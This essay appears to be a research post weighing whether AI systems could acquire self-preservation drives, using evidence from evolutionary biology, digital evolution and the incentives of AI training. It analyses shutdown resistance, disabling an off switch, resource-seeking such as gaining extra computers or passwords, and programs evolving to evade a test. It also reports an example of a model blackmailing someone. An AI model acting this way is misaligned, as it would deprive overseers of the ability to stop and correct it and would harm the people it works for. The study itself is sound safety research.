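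*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* makes the best case for studying the evolutionary record anyway. It imagines alien scientists who have digital models of sharks and dolphins but know nothing about water. They could probably work out a good deal of physics from the animals' shared shape. The post suggests that traits that evolved repeatedly might likewise reveal pressures that also act on AI. Submarines didn't evolve, but engineers give them streamlined hulls because they have to move through the same water.

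The comparison works for submarines because we know that they face the same problem as dolphins. Whether AI systems face the same problem as animals is disputed. Animals have to avoid starvation and predators and live long enough to breed, and it isn't obvious that a model in training faces anything comparable. Even according to the post, some traits that researchers assume to be convergent may not carry over to advanced AI.

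### The same standard for sceptics

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun inferred that AI systems lack a survival instinct because they did not evolve. That follows only if natural selection is the only source of self-preserving dispositions. If there are other sources, an AI system could have such dispositions without having evolved.

An AI system's drive to preserve itself could have at least three other sources. The system might infer that it needs to keep running, as Hinton expects. It might acquire human attitudes to death, either from text or, in a case Bostrom considered in 2012, because its makers copied a human brain. Developers might also build the drive in. Zador and LeCun cite with approval science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids harming humans, but his Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to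 Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, an essay for Human Progress, Boudry says developers should reject the Third Law for that reason.

Suppose that each of these three sources independently has a 20% chance of giving a system the disposition. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If each has a 2% chance, the total is about 6%. The disagreement is entirely about these percentages, and the fact that AI did not evolve doesn't help settle them. But Boudry's proposal for conditional, time-limited goals is a reason to assign a low percentage to inference as a source.

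Sceptics also rely on observations that are as uninformative as the animal record. Boudry's example is a chess program that doesn't resist being switched off. Heylighen writes that if the electricity failed, an AI system would stop and do nothing to restore it. We would expect both whether or not instrumental convergence is true, because a chess program can't foresee or prevent being unplugged, and a language model that only answers questions can't repair a power supply. If the chess observation has a probability of 0.99 when instrumental convergence is true and 1 when it is false, it lowers a prior of 30% to 29.8%.

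The same goes for Heylighen's contrast between his thirsty animal and a river, which does nothing to refill itself. The animal differs from the river both in having evolved and in being able to plan. Until recently, everything that could plan had evolved, and neither animals nor rivers can show which of the two differences matters.

The sceptics' point does weaken the prediction that AI systems will have animal-like motives. The best reason to expect hunger or fear in a system is that it evolved, and Bostrom agrees that this reason does not apply to AI. But the point does not count against an inferred need to survive.

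### Can self-preservation be a subgoal?

Ezequiel Di Paolo's objection is more fundamental, because it would rule out the inference as well. He works within the enactive approach, a research programme that grew out of the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They coined "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what a living cell does. Its chemical reactions make the parts of the cell, including the membrane, and those parts keep the reactions going. In 2005 Di Paolo pointed out that a cell has to let in matter and energy to produce itself, but also has to close itself off to remain distinct from its surroundings. It survives by adjusting the balance between these conflicting needs from moment to moment, so some things are good for it and others are bad.

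A language model has no stake in what it does. Producing the wrong word leaves it unchanged, whereas a cell that lets in the wrong molecule may die. The self-maintaining body that Di Paolo requires would create a stake, because its parts would depend on each other and on their surroundings, and none of this support would be guaranteed. He imagined a robot whose skills weaken without use but which can overheat when it uses them. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Quanta Magazine concludes that Hinton's argument fails on this view, since self-preservation can't be a subgoal and "has to be the core goal".

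Hinton assumes that the system has a goal and asks what follows from it. The strongest form of the objection challenges that assumption. One could argue that a system with nothing at stake has no goals of its own, that people merely describe it as if it had some, and that a goal that exists only in the description can't give the system a reason to survive.

This may be correct about reasons, but a goal supplied by someone else is enough to produce the behaviour. An electric car's route planner adds charging stops to a long journey because a car with a flat battery won't arrive. The planner has nothing to gain or lose, but keeping the car running is a subgoal of reaching the driver's destination. The example supports only part of Hinton's claim, because programmers built the need for charging into the software. Hinton expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to discover such a need for itself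 and act on it. His short statement leaves out the conditions under which acting on it would be worthwhile.

Some animals also don't seem to fit the claim that self-maintaining systems put their own existence first. Di Paolo joked that a truly autonomous robot would refuse to go to Mars and tell you to go instead. But a male redback spider, which maintains itself as precariously as any animal, somersaults onto the female's fangs, and a honeybee worker stings and dies. Treating the colony as the self-maintaining system would account for the bee, but not for the redback, which has no colony.

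The enactive view also does not guarantee that machines will stay indifferent to what happens to them. Di Paolo thinks an artefact that cares is conceivable, and Sims wants engineers to work towards one. Sims thinks something essential is missing from a robot that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does not try to avoid being damaged by them. If engineers succeeded, they would have deliberately given a machine something much closer to an animal's survival drive than anything Hinton describes.

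### Heylighen's objection from computation

Heylighen also argues that no agent, however intelligent, could eliminate all obstacles to its goal. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no machine could examine them all. The real world is far less tidy than chess. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, lightning, burrowing rodents and every living person, and then how its precautions affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites would lead to more rust.

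This argument works well against a planner that must find the perfect plan, but poorly against one that looks for a good plan. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Heylighen calculates that a 500-word answer could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, yet language models write useful answers every day. Similarly, the coffee robot has to notice only one person and one switch, not list every obstacle.

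He replies that an agent can ignore most possibilities only if it can tell which ones are relevant, and that language models learned relevance from human writing, along with human values. They choose each step because it is a plausible continuation, not because it serves one overriding goal. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would therefore never propose human flesh as raw material. He also argues that values limit one another, much as the crack of a twig can make an approaching animal turn back.

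The reply makes the most extreme plans look unlikely for systems that work in this way, but it is less reassuring about ordinary plans. In human writing, people with a job to finish often ask for more time, keep backup copies and avoid the colleague who might call the project off, so these are plausible continuations too. Whether a model would also evade a shutdown command depends on what else it has learned, and on how far later training makes it favour steps that finish the task over steps that sound like something a person would do. Heylighen's conclusion that takeover scenarios are "astronomically implausible" is far more confident than his argument supports.

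### Harm without caring

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun remarked that a virus can kill a person despite being infinitely less intelligent. He meant that people could defeat a very intelligent machine by physical means. His example equally supports the concern that a machine without evolved drives could kill people, since a virus can do so without caring about anything.

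Several of the critics accept that AI systems can do harm without having drives. Heylighen describes a model that, to help a user who is about to be fired, digs up incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can train models not to do such things, but the model in his example takes a harmful instrumental step even though, on his account, it has no drives. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Boudry says that role-play can be "functionally equivalent to deception", and that this is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and money.

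Whether AI systems can care about survival doesn't settle whether they could do damage by trying to keep running, but it does affect what behaviour to expect and how to stop it. If a model resists shutdown because it has inferred that shutting down would leave its task unfinished, it should stop resisting when someone cancels the task, provided it accepts the cancellation. If it is playing a part suggested by the scene in its instructions, changing the scene should change its behaviour. A model with something like an animal's fear of death would keep resisting after both changes.

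## What happens to survival drives when selection changes

The ordinary animal record is a weaker test of instrumental convergence than cases where something other than an individual's own survival determines what gets copied. Biologists and computer scientists have studied several approximate cases, including lizards on islands with few predators, foxes bred for tameness and small robots bred for speed.

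According to the direct-selection hypothesis, a survival drive arises only where survival determines which variants remain, and it fades when that stops. According to the by-product hypothesis, optimisation for other things also tends to produce survival drives, because staying alive helps with those things. Both predict that a useless defence will fade. Their predictions differ only where the process doesn't score survival itself but survival still helps with what it does score.

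### Lizards on islands

Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk right up to them. He thought they had lost their escape behaviour because they had few or no predators. *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) tested this idea on 66 lizard species from islands and continents, using published measurements of how close a researcher walking at a steady pace could get before the lizard ran.

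Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and the difference was greater on islands farther from the mainland. Among the 25 island lizards, distance from the mainland, body size and the approaching person's walking speed together accounted for about 65% of the variation in how close they let people come. After accounting for these factors, closely related lizards were no more alike in this behaviour than others, which suggests that it can change quickly. Cooper and colleagues cite a population that became tamer within 30 years of its introduction to an island with fewer predators.

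The formula for when selection favours taking a risk explains why a lizard might stop running away. Suppose that staying to feed adds 0.01 offspring, and that the lizard can expect two more offspring if it lives. Running away is then worthwhile only if staying carries more than a 0.5% chance of death. If there are no predators, that chance is close to zero, so a lizard that runs loses a meal and is hardly any safer.

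Both hypotheses predict this result, so it counts only against the idea that a survival drive sustains itself once acquired. Selection for survival has not stopped on these islands either, since the lizards still have to find food and avoid overheating. Cooper and colleagues also had no direct evidence that reduced predation produced the tameness, and *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island behaviour, warns that many studies suggest a cause without demonstrating it. Some island animals may instead be tame because they have never learned to be afraid.

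Some island populations are exceptions. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that 58.2% of lizards escaped when researchers chased them on seven islands, compared with 14.4% on the neighbouring peninsula. It raises the possibility that specimen collectors had made the island lizards wary, in which case the collectors had taken the place of the missing predators. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* describes an island population of rattlesnakes that is more defensive than its mainland relatives.

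### Which defences last

The biologist Daniel Blumstein proposed that prey keep their defences against a missing predator as long as at least one other predator remains. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* explains that prey species with several predators evolve their defences as a package, so they can't easily lose one without weakening the others. Watching for movement, for instance, helps against both hawks and cats. If every predator disappears, the package becomes useless and may fade quickly.

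Kangaroos and wallabies seem to fit this pattern. So do the lizards in *What Need for Speed?*, which sprinted fastest on islands with predatory mammals, slower on islands with only other kinds of predator, and slowest on islands with no predators. Most of these islands had been cut off for between 1,000 and 10,000 years. The evidence from birds is mixed. *Responses to terrestrial nest predators by endemic and introduced Hawaiian birds* found that the red-billed leiothrix, a species introduced to Hawaii, reacted strongly both to rats, which it lives with now, and to a model of a snake, a predator from its past. A second introduced species responded very differently to the snake.

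Some defences last far longer. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* reports that California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes more than 70,000 years after losing contact with them. The paper also describes a hypothesis that a defence can persist after the predator is gone if keeping it does little harm.

A useless defence disappears faster the more it reduces an animal's number of offspring. Suppose that 1% of a population lacks the defence and has slightly more offspring as a result. If the advantage is 1% per generation, this group takes about 920 generations to reach 99% of the population. If it is 0.01%, the group takes about 92,000. Fleeing from every large animal interrupts feeding many times a day, while the ability to recognise snakes does almost no harm where there are none. A drive that survives a change in selection may therefore just be slow to disappear.

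The drives to eat and to fight rivals can strengthen while the fear of predators weakens. *The blue lizard spandrel and the island syndrome* compared an island population of lizards with one on the nearby mainland. The island lizards threatened or attacked each other 1.95 times an hour in the field, versus 1.05 times on the mainland, and they ate their prey faster. Weaker predation may be part of the reason, since it lets a population grow until its members compete harder for food and space.

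Selection also can't keep a defence in case it becomes useful again. Island tameness left many species helpless when people arrived with cats and rats, and an estimated 95% of the bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 have happened on islands, according to *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness*.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In breeder selection, people decide which animals reproduce. Boudry's comparison of AI development to domestication relies on this kind of selection, and in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry defends the comparison against critics. The best-known experiment began in 1959, when the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox that farmers kept for fur.

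*Human Social Evolution* reports that most of the first foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, but a few were more curious. The experimenters bred from about the tamest 10% of each generation. Several generations later, the foxes sought contact with people. According to *Being a Dog*, they also had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood.

Strong selection can change a population this quickly. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 10% of foxes are on average about 1.75 standard deviations tamer than the population as a whole. If only these foxes breed, and their offspring inherit 30% of this difference, the average shifts by about half a standard deviation per generation. After six generations, the typical fox is tamer than about 99.9% of the original foxes. This assumes that tameness keeps varying as much as it did at the start.

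Critics have pointed out that Belyaev's experiment did not start with wild foxes. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had kept foxes that had beautiful fur and would breed in captivity. By 1959 the line had spent about 50 years on farms. Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued that many of the physical changes people credit to the experiment had happened before it began. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* tested this on skulls. Tame and unselected farmed foxes differed less from each other than either group did from wild foxes, although the samples were small.

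This criticism matters most for the claim that breeding for tameness also produces features such as short snouts and floppy ears. It weakens the finding about fear less, because most of the founding foxes were still frightened or aggressive after those 50 years. But the experiment can't show how quickly fear would fade in wild foxes.

It is also unclear how broadly the foxes' fear faded. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* reports that some researchers use "tame" to mean only that an animal fears people less, while others mean that it reacts less to stress of any kind or even notices less of its surroundings. The fall in cortisol suggests a broad change. So does *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs*, which reports that the stress systems of domestic animals react less than those of their wild relatives to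 the same stressors.

Tame foxes still eat, drink and pull away from pain. A fox that refused food would die before it could breed, however friendly it was. Selection for survival continued in Belyaev's experiment, but he also excluded fearful foxes from breeding. Both hypotheses predict that fear of people would fade and hunger would remain.

### Silk moths and hens

People in China domesticated the silk moth about 5,000 years ago and have bred it for its silk. Its wild relative flies, but the domestic adult can only flutter its wings and walk. Keepers bring the caterpillars mulberry leaves and put the adults together to mate, so a moth gains nothing by flying away. The caterpillars also seldom wander in search of food. But they eat almost constantly, and adult males still walk towards the scent of a female.

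Breeding for silk favours hunger, because a caterpillar needs to eat a lot to make silk. The caterpillar's appetite therefore fits the by-product hypothesis, but it can't show that breeding for silk would have produced hunger in an animal that lacked it. The caterpillar's wild ancestors were already hungry, and a caterpillar without an appetite would starve whatever the breeder wanted.

Hens of the commercial egg-laying breeds have largely lost a different kind of drive, the urge to sit on their eggs. A hen that goes broody stops laying and sits for about three weeks, leaving her eggs only briefly to feed. If she would otherwise lay 300 eggs a year, she lays about 17 fewer, and fewer still if she then looks after chicks. Breeders have therefore favoured hens that keep laying. In the wild, a hen that would not sit on her eggs would leave no offspring, but breeders could remove this drive once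 incubators could hatch the eggs.

However, broodiness is a drive to hatch eggs rather than to survive. A broody hen loses weight and is easier for a predator to catch, so a hen that never sits may look after herself better than her ancestors did. Modern hens still compete for food and establish a pecking order. Breeding for eggs removed the behaviour that interfered with laying and left the hen's other drives largely intact.

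### Cells that die without a signal

The cells of an animal's body descend from single-celled organisms that had to keep themselves alive. In 1992 the biologist Martin Raff proposed that most animal cells now carry the machinery to kill themselves, and will do so unless other cells keep sending them chemical signals that prevent it. In this process, called programmed cell death, the cell shrinks, cuts up its own DNA and breaks into pieces, which its neighbours absorb.

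This arrangement helps the body match its number of cells to its needs. A growing animal produces more nerve cells than it will use, and those that fail to connect with a target get too little of the signal and die. A cell that drifts into the wrong organ also tends to die, because the signals there are different. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, 131 of the 1,090 body cells that form during development die in this way, nearly always the same ones.

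Body cells can be this expendable because they don't compete to found the next generation. A skin cell's genes reach the animal's offspring only through eggs or sperm, which carry copies of the same genes. In Hamilton's terms, the relatedness between cells is close to 1, and a body cell, like a honeybee worker or a doomed bacterium, loses little reproduction of its own by dying.

Cancer begins when this arrangement breaks down. Cells acquire mutations as they divide, some mutations make a cell divide more often or survive longer, and its daughter cells inherit them. This meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection inside a single body. A line of cells that grows by 1% per generation will be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 generations. About half of human cancers have a mutation in *TP53*, a gene that can make damaged cells kill themselves.

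Future consequences don't affect this selection either. A successful tumour can kill the body it depends on, and then it usually dies too. A few cancers have outlived their original hosts by spreading between animals, including one that dogs have passed on during mating for thousands of years.

The direct-selection hypothesis explains both why cells became expendable when selection acted mainly on whole bodies and why they become hard to kill when they start competing with one another. The by-product hypothesis can explain both too, because a cell's survival helps the body only while the cell is useful. But cell death does show that we can't infer a survival drive from ancestry alone, since the descendants of organisms that survived for billions of years can evolve to die on cue.

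### Programs that copy themselves

Computer programs avoid the problem of ancestry, because a researcher can start evolution from a program with no history. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which programs copy themselves with occasional errors. The first program, described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. Most of his runs used memory that had room for 60,000 instructions, or about 750 such programs. The programs competed for memory and processor time as animals compete for space and energy.

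This is open selection, meaning that nobody decides which variants remain. Ray did have to build in death, using a routine called the "reaper" that removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without it, the programs would have lived forever and left no room for new ones.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but parasites appeared the first time the system ran without crashing. The parasites had lost their copying instructions and used a neighbour's, so they were shorter and could reproduce with less work. Other programs then evolved immunity, and some took processor time from the parasites.

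The behaviour of these programs shows that open selection can produce competition for resources in software, starting from a program that could only copy itself. None of them inherited a competitive drive from an animal. But their behaviour is not evidence for the by-product hypothesis, because Tierra selected programs only for being copied.

A later system, Avida, provides a digital version of the island experiments. Its programs obtain resources by performing logical operations on numbers. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) added parasites that could infect any program that performed at least one of the same operations as they did. A parasite took 80% of its host's processor time. Hosts could escape by switching to an operation that the parasites couldn't perform, usually a more complex one.

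The most complex operation, which checks whether two numbers are equal, evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. In another set of runs, Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through. These hosts ended up much less complex than those that still had parasites, but more complex than those that had never had any. Some of the defence therefore remained after the danger had gone, as it did with the squirrels' recognition of snakes.

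Lehman and colleagues also describe the computer scientist Charles Ofria's attempt to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying rates rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by comparing each program with its ancestors while it ran in the main environment. The programs could evolve to evade the test without any awareness of it, because those that happened to copy slowly during the test survived.

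### Programs scored on an outside task

A genetic algorithm works more like selective breeding. It scores each design in a population on a task the researcher has chosen, then makes altered copies of the best. The designs don't copy themselves, and the score need not measure survival, so here the two hypotheses can predict different results.

In many such experiments, nothing like a survival drive appears. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, selecting them for average ground speed over a ten-second life. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. Every creature lived for ten seconds whatever it did, so it had nothing to gain from protecting itself. Another system evolved repairs for faulty computer programs and limited the programs' processor time. It produced programs that stayed within the limit by sleeping forever. A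 drive to acquire more processor time would have lowered their score.

A team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the video game *Q\*bert*, and the agent learned to jump to its death. It lured an enemy into following it off the platform and collected points for the kill. Because of a bug, the game didn't count this as a lost life, so the agent could do it again and again. Dying did not reduce the time the agent had left to score points, and the agent did not evolve to avoid dying.

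Floreano and Mondada got a very different result in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*. They evolved the controller of a wheeled robot, 55 mm across, that moved around a small walled arena. At each step the robot scored points for turning its wheels fast and staying away from walls. Its simulated battery lasted 50 steps on a full charge and recharged at once when the robot reached a patch of black floor under a light in one corner. The scoring rule did not include the battery or the corner, and the robot earned no points while it was there.

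The controllers began with random settings. After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best robot drove around at nearly full speed. It returned to the charging corner when its battery was down to about 10%, roughly five steps before it would have run out, and stayed only long enough to turn round. Floreano and Mondada also tested it from four starting places. It avoided the corner when the battery was full and drove straight there when the battery was nearly empty. The researchers describe recharging as a subgoal that the robot created itself.

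The by-product hypothesis predicts this behaviour. A defender of the direct-selection hypothesis can reply that the score indirectly rewarded longer life. Floreano and Mondada added up a robot's points from every step and divided the total by 150, the maximum number of steps in a life. A robot that never recharged stopped after 50 steps, so it could reach at most a third of the highest possible score. If they had divided by the number of steps the robot lived, visiting the charger would have lowered its average, and selection would have favoured robots that stayed away.

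The reply is correct, but it removes much of the difference between the hypotheses. Nobody rewarded the robot for surviving. It evolved to recharge because a longer life gave it more time to earn points for something else, as the conditional version of instrumental convergence predicts. A trip to the charger took a few steps and could extend its life by up to 50. The same reasoning explains why Sims's creatures and the *Q\*bert* agent did nothing similar. Living longer either would have earned them no extra points or was not at stake.

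Even a very useful survival drive may fail to evolve. Floreano and Mondada repeated their result from different starting settings, but when they put obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robot never learned to recharge regularly. When they added the obstacles later, the best robots reached the charger from only a few starting positions, even after almost 1,000 hours of evolution. Recharging was just as useful as before, but small random changes were less likely to produce it.

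Genetic algorithms can favour another kind of persistence that nobody scores. Evolved computer programs often fill up with useless code. Lehman and colleagues explain that this code protects a program's offspring, because a random change is less likely to hit an instruction that matters. Suppose two programs perform equally well and each has ten essential instructions, but one has ten useless instructions and the other has 90. If each copy contains one random change, half of the first program's offspring escape harm, compared with 90% of the second's. After five generations, about 3% of the first program's descendants are still unharmed, compared with 59% of the second's.

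A process that repeatedly copies the best designs with errors selects for being copied intact as well as for a high score. In one experiment that let programs evolve their own mutation rate, the rate evolved to zero. Selection for intact copying acts on lineages and doesn't give any program a motive to stay alive.

### Evolved drives and inferred ones

Selection built or removed each of these drives separately. For most of the animals, we can't tell whether a remaining drive serves the new kind of selection or is left over from the old. The robots are more informative because they started with no drive to recharge and acquired one under a score that didn't include recharging. By the Bayesian standard, this result is some evidence that optimisation for other things can produce survival drives. But it comes from one small robot in one arena, and it depended on a score that added up over a lifetime.

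None of the systems in these cases worked out that it needed to survive. The robot could find its way to the charger, but its controller had only five units between its sensors and its motors, and nothing suggests it could reason about what would happen if the battery ran out. Its recharging was more like eating out of hunger than like the novelist's decision to take her heart pills.

A planner that had inferred its need to survive would respond to change based on what it knew, without waiting for selection. Island birds lost their fear over many generations and had no defence when rats arrived, but a planner that knew about rats could have taken precautions in advance. Ground squirrels have kept watching for rattlesnakes through 70,000 years without them. A planner could stop as soon as it learned that the snakes had gone. The speed at which evolved drives fade is therefore weak evidence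 of how quickly a planner would give up an inferred one.

Selective breeding could also have a different effect on an animal that can plan. Belyaev chose foxes by how they behaved towards a gloved hand. A frightened fox that understood the test and wanted to breed would have had a reason to act friendly. His experiment can't show how often that would happen, because none of his foxes understood the test.

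## What AI training rewards

Floreano and Mondada's robot evolved to recharge because a longer life gave it more time to score points. Whether a modern AI model has a comparable reason to keep running depends on what its developers score, which changes between stages of training.

### Predicting the next word

A language model starts with random parameters. For each passage of human text, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Its score depends only on the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. The usual measure is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. A probability of 10% gives a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. The training program then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. If the same passage came up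 again, the model might assign the right word a probability of 12%, for a loss of about 2.1.

Nothing a model does during pretraining can prolong its existence. Its predictions don't affect which text it is given next, so it can't use them to get more training or an easier passage.

Natural selection removes the variants that fail, whereas a training step only edits the model, which then goes on to the next passage. Heylighen compares reinforcement learning to evolution because it strengthens successful responses and weakens the others until they disappear. In that comparison, though, selection acts on the responses rather than on the model. A habit of answering politely can last through training without helping to keep the model running. Developers also abandon some models and copy others, but that choice is between whole models and is not part of what training scores.

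### Tuning on examples and preferences

A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good replies, using the same loss as before, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next, a person or another AI model compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict these choices and then adjust the language model to write replies that the second model rates highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they skip the second model and train the language model directly to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

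Both methods score a finished reply, and the score doesn't depend on whether the model continues to exist. But a reply can be about survival, as when a user threatens to delete the model. Training then makes the model more likely to accept deletion calmly or to plead movingly, depending on which reply raters prefer. Preference tuning can therefore add or remove behaviour that looks like a survival drive, even though the model's existence was never at stake.

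Heylighen expects this stage to make models submissive, even sycophantic, because it rewards them for pleasing their users. That describes the incentive fairly, but a model that doesn't give up easily may also please a user who badly wants a job finished.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks

In the next stage, the model works on problems whose answers a program can check. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes whatever it wrote in the better attempts more likely.

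Being stopped can now affect the score. For example, a model that reaches its length limit halfway through a proof gets no points for it. However, the model usually can't change the limit, and when an attempt fails, the same model starts another. It loses only the points for that attempt, unlike a rat that makes a fatal mistake and loses everything it could have done later.

### What an agent loses when it is stopped

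Some reinforcement learning agents collect rewards over many steps. Researchers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a reward of 1 per step and a factor of 0.99, continuing forever is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

With five steps left, continuing is worth (1 − 0.99⁵)/(1 − 0.99), or about 4.9. So the agent with no fixed end loses about 20 times as much if someone stops it.

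The discount factor can also stand for a chance of survival. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets it as the probability that the episode continues at each step. An agent that doesn't discount, but whose episode has a 1% chance of ending at each step, can expect the same total of 100. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists the shutdown of a robot and the death of an organism among the possible endings. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) applies the idea to an organism that accumulates fitness, for which a factor of 0.95 corresponds to an average life of 19 periods after the first.

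Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) explain in *Why wait?* that biologists derive the discount rate from a population's death rate and growth rate, whereas AI researchers mostly choose it for convenience. If animals have a 4% chance of dying each year and their population grows by 1% a year, offspring produced a year later count for about 5% less. This calculation is incomplete even for animals, because mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those researchers observe.

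Discounting doesn't make an AI system fear its end, despite the shared mathematics. A fixed discount factor applies whatever the agent does, so the agent can gain only if its actions affect a real chance of being stopped. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.99, and a person stops it with a probability of 1% at each step. Continuing is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, and permanently disabling the off switch raises this to 100. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same act raises the value only from 1.98 to 2. An agent's reason to prevent a stop therefore depends heavily on how far ahead its training makes it look.

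Whether an agent gains by avoiding shutdown also depends on the sign of the reward. To make an agent hurry, designers often subtract a point for each step. With 100 steps left, an agent that cannot finish its task expects −100 from continuing and 0 from being stopped, so it does best by getting itself stopped. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that an agent can gain either by preventing its shutdown or by causing it.

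These calculations assume that someone interrupts the agent during training. If no one ever does, a policy that would comply with an attempt to stop it earns the same reward as one that would resist but otherwise acts identically. The training objective therefore favours neither, and which one emerges depends on what else the model has learned.

### Learners that accept interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to keep a learning agent from learning to avoid interruptions. In its main example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its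 owners wanted the boxes from outside.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so they treated an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions and not as part of the task. They then examined two standard learning rules for estimating how much reward each action leads to. Q-learning bases its estimates on the best available next action, while Sarsa bases them on the action that actually follows. If a person forces the robot into a poor action, Sarsa lowers its estimate for whatever led there, and the robot learns to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Q-learning's estimates don't change in this way because they don't depend on the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with one small change, in which its estimates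 use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

This disproves the claim that every system that learns from reward will learn to resist interruption. But the proof for these two rules assumes the agent can get from any situation to any other, which a permanent shutdown makes impossible. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that one such family, policy-gradient methods, is not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning on language models, so the 2016 guarantee does not cover those models.

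### Long tasks, access and computing power

Training can also favour survival or resource-seeking without scoring either, for example by rewarding success on tasks where extra resources help. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task and succeeds in four, for an average score of 0.25. A common method strengthens whatever the model did in each successful attempt by 0.75 (its score minus the average) and weakens whatever it did in each failed one by 0.25.

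Suppose that the model gained access to a second computer in six of the attempts, and that three of these succeeded. The net push towards gaining access is 3 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 1.5. Only one of the other ten attempts succeeded, so the net push towards not gaining access is 0.75 − 9 × 0.25 = −1.5. Training therefore favours gaining access to the computer, even though the objective scores only the finished program. It would also favour acquiring passwords, money or a way round a time limit wherever these made success more likely.

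A model working on a month-long engineering project would have many uses for a second computer, unlike one solving a short arithmetic problem. Over many such projects, a model might acquire a general habit of gathering resources, much as natural selection gave animals hunger. This is plausible given how the training works, but there is little direct evidence of how far such habits carry over to new tasks.

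Training can also unintentionally reward an agent for avoiding an ending. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so that it wouldn't lose.

### Motives learned from human text

Next-word prediction doesn't reward a model for surviving, but the model learns from text written by people, and natural selection shaped their motives and therefore their writing. A novelist who describes a prisoner facing execution will probably have him beg, bargain or try to escape. To predict the story well, a model must assign high probability to those continuations. It could then produce a plea for its own life in a conversation that resembles the story.

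Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied how language models behave in a simulated world where agents need energy to live. To explain the behaviour, they argue that human writing is full of survival rules that evolution refined, and that models absorb these rules as part of acting sensibly. They did not test this explanation, which would require comparing their models with others trained on text that contains fewer such rules.

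*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) also attributes models' talk of survival to what people write about it, in which pleading, self-justification and fear recur, but denies that such talk reveals any wish to live. Heylighen similarly distinguishes a model's "acquired preferences" from an organism's "inherent values". The distinction matters for whether a model can suffer, but a model without inherent values can still do damage.

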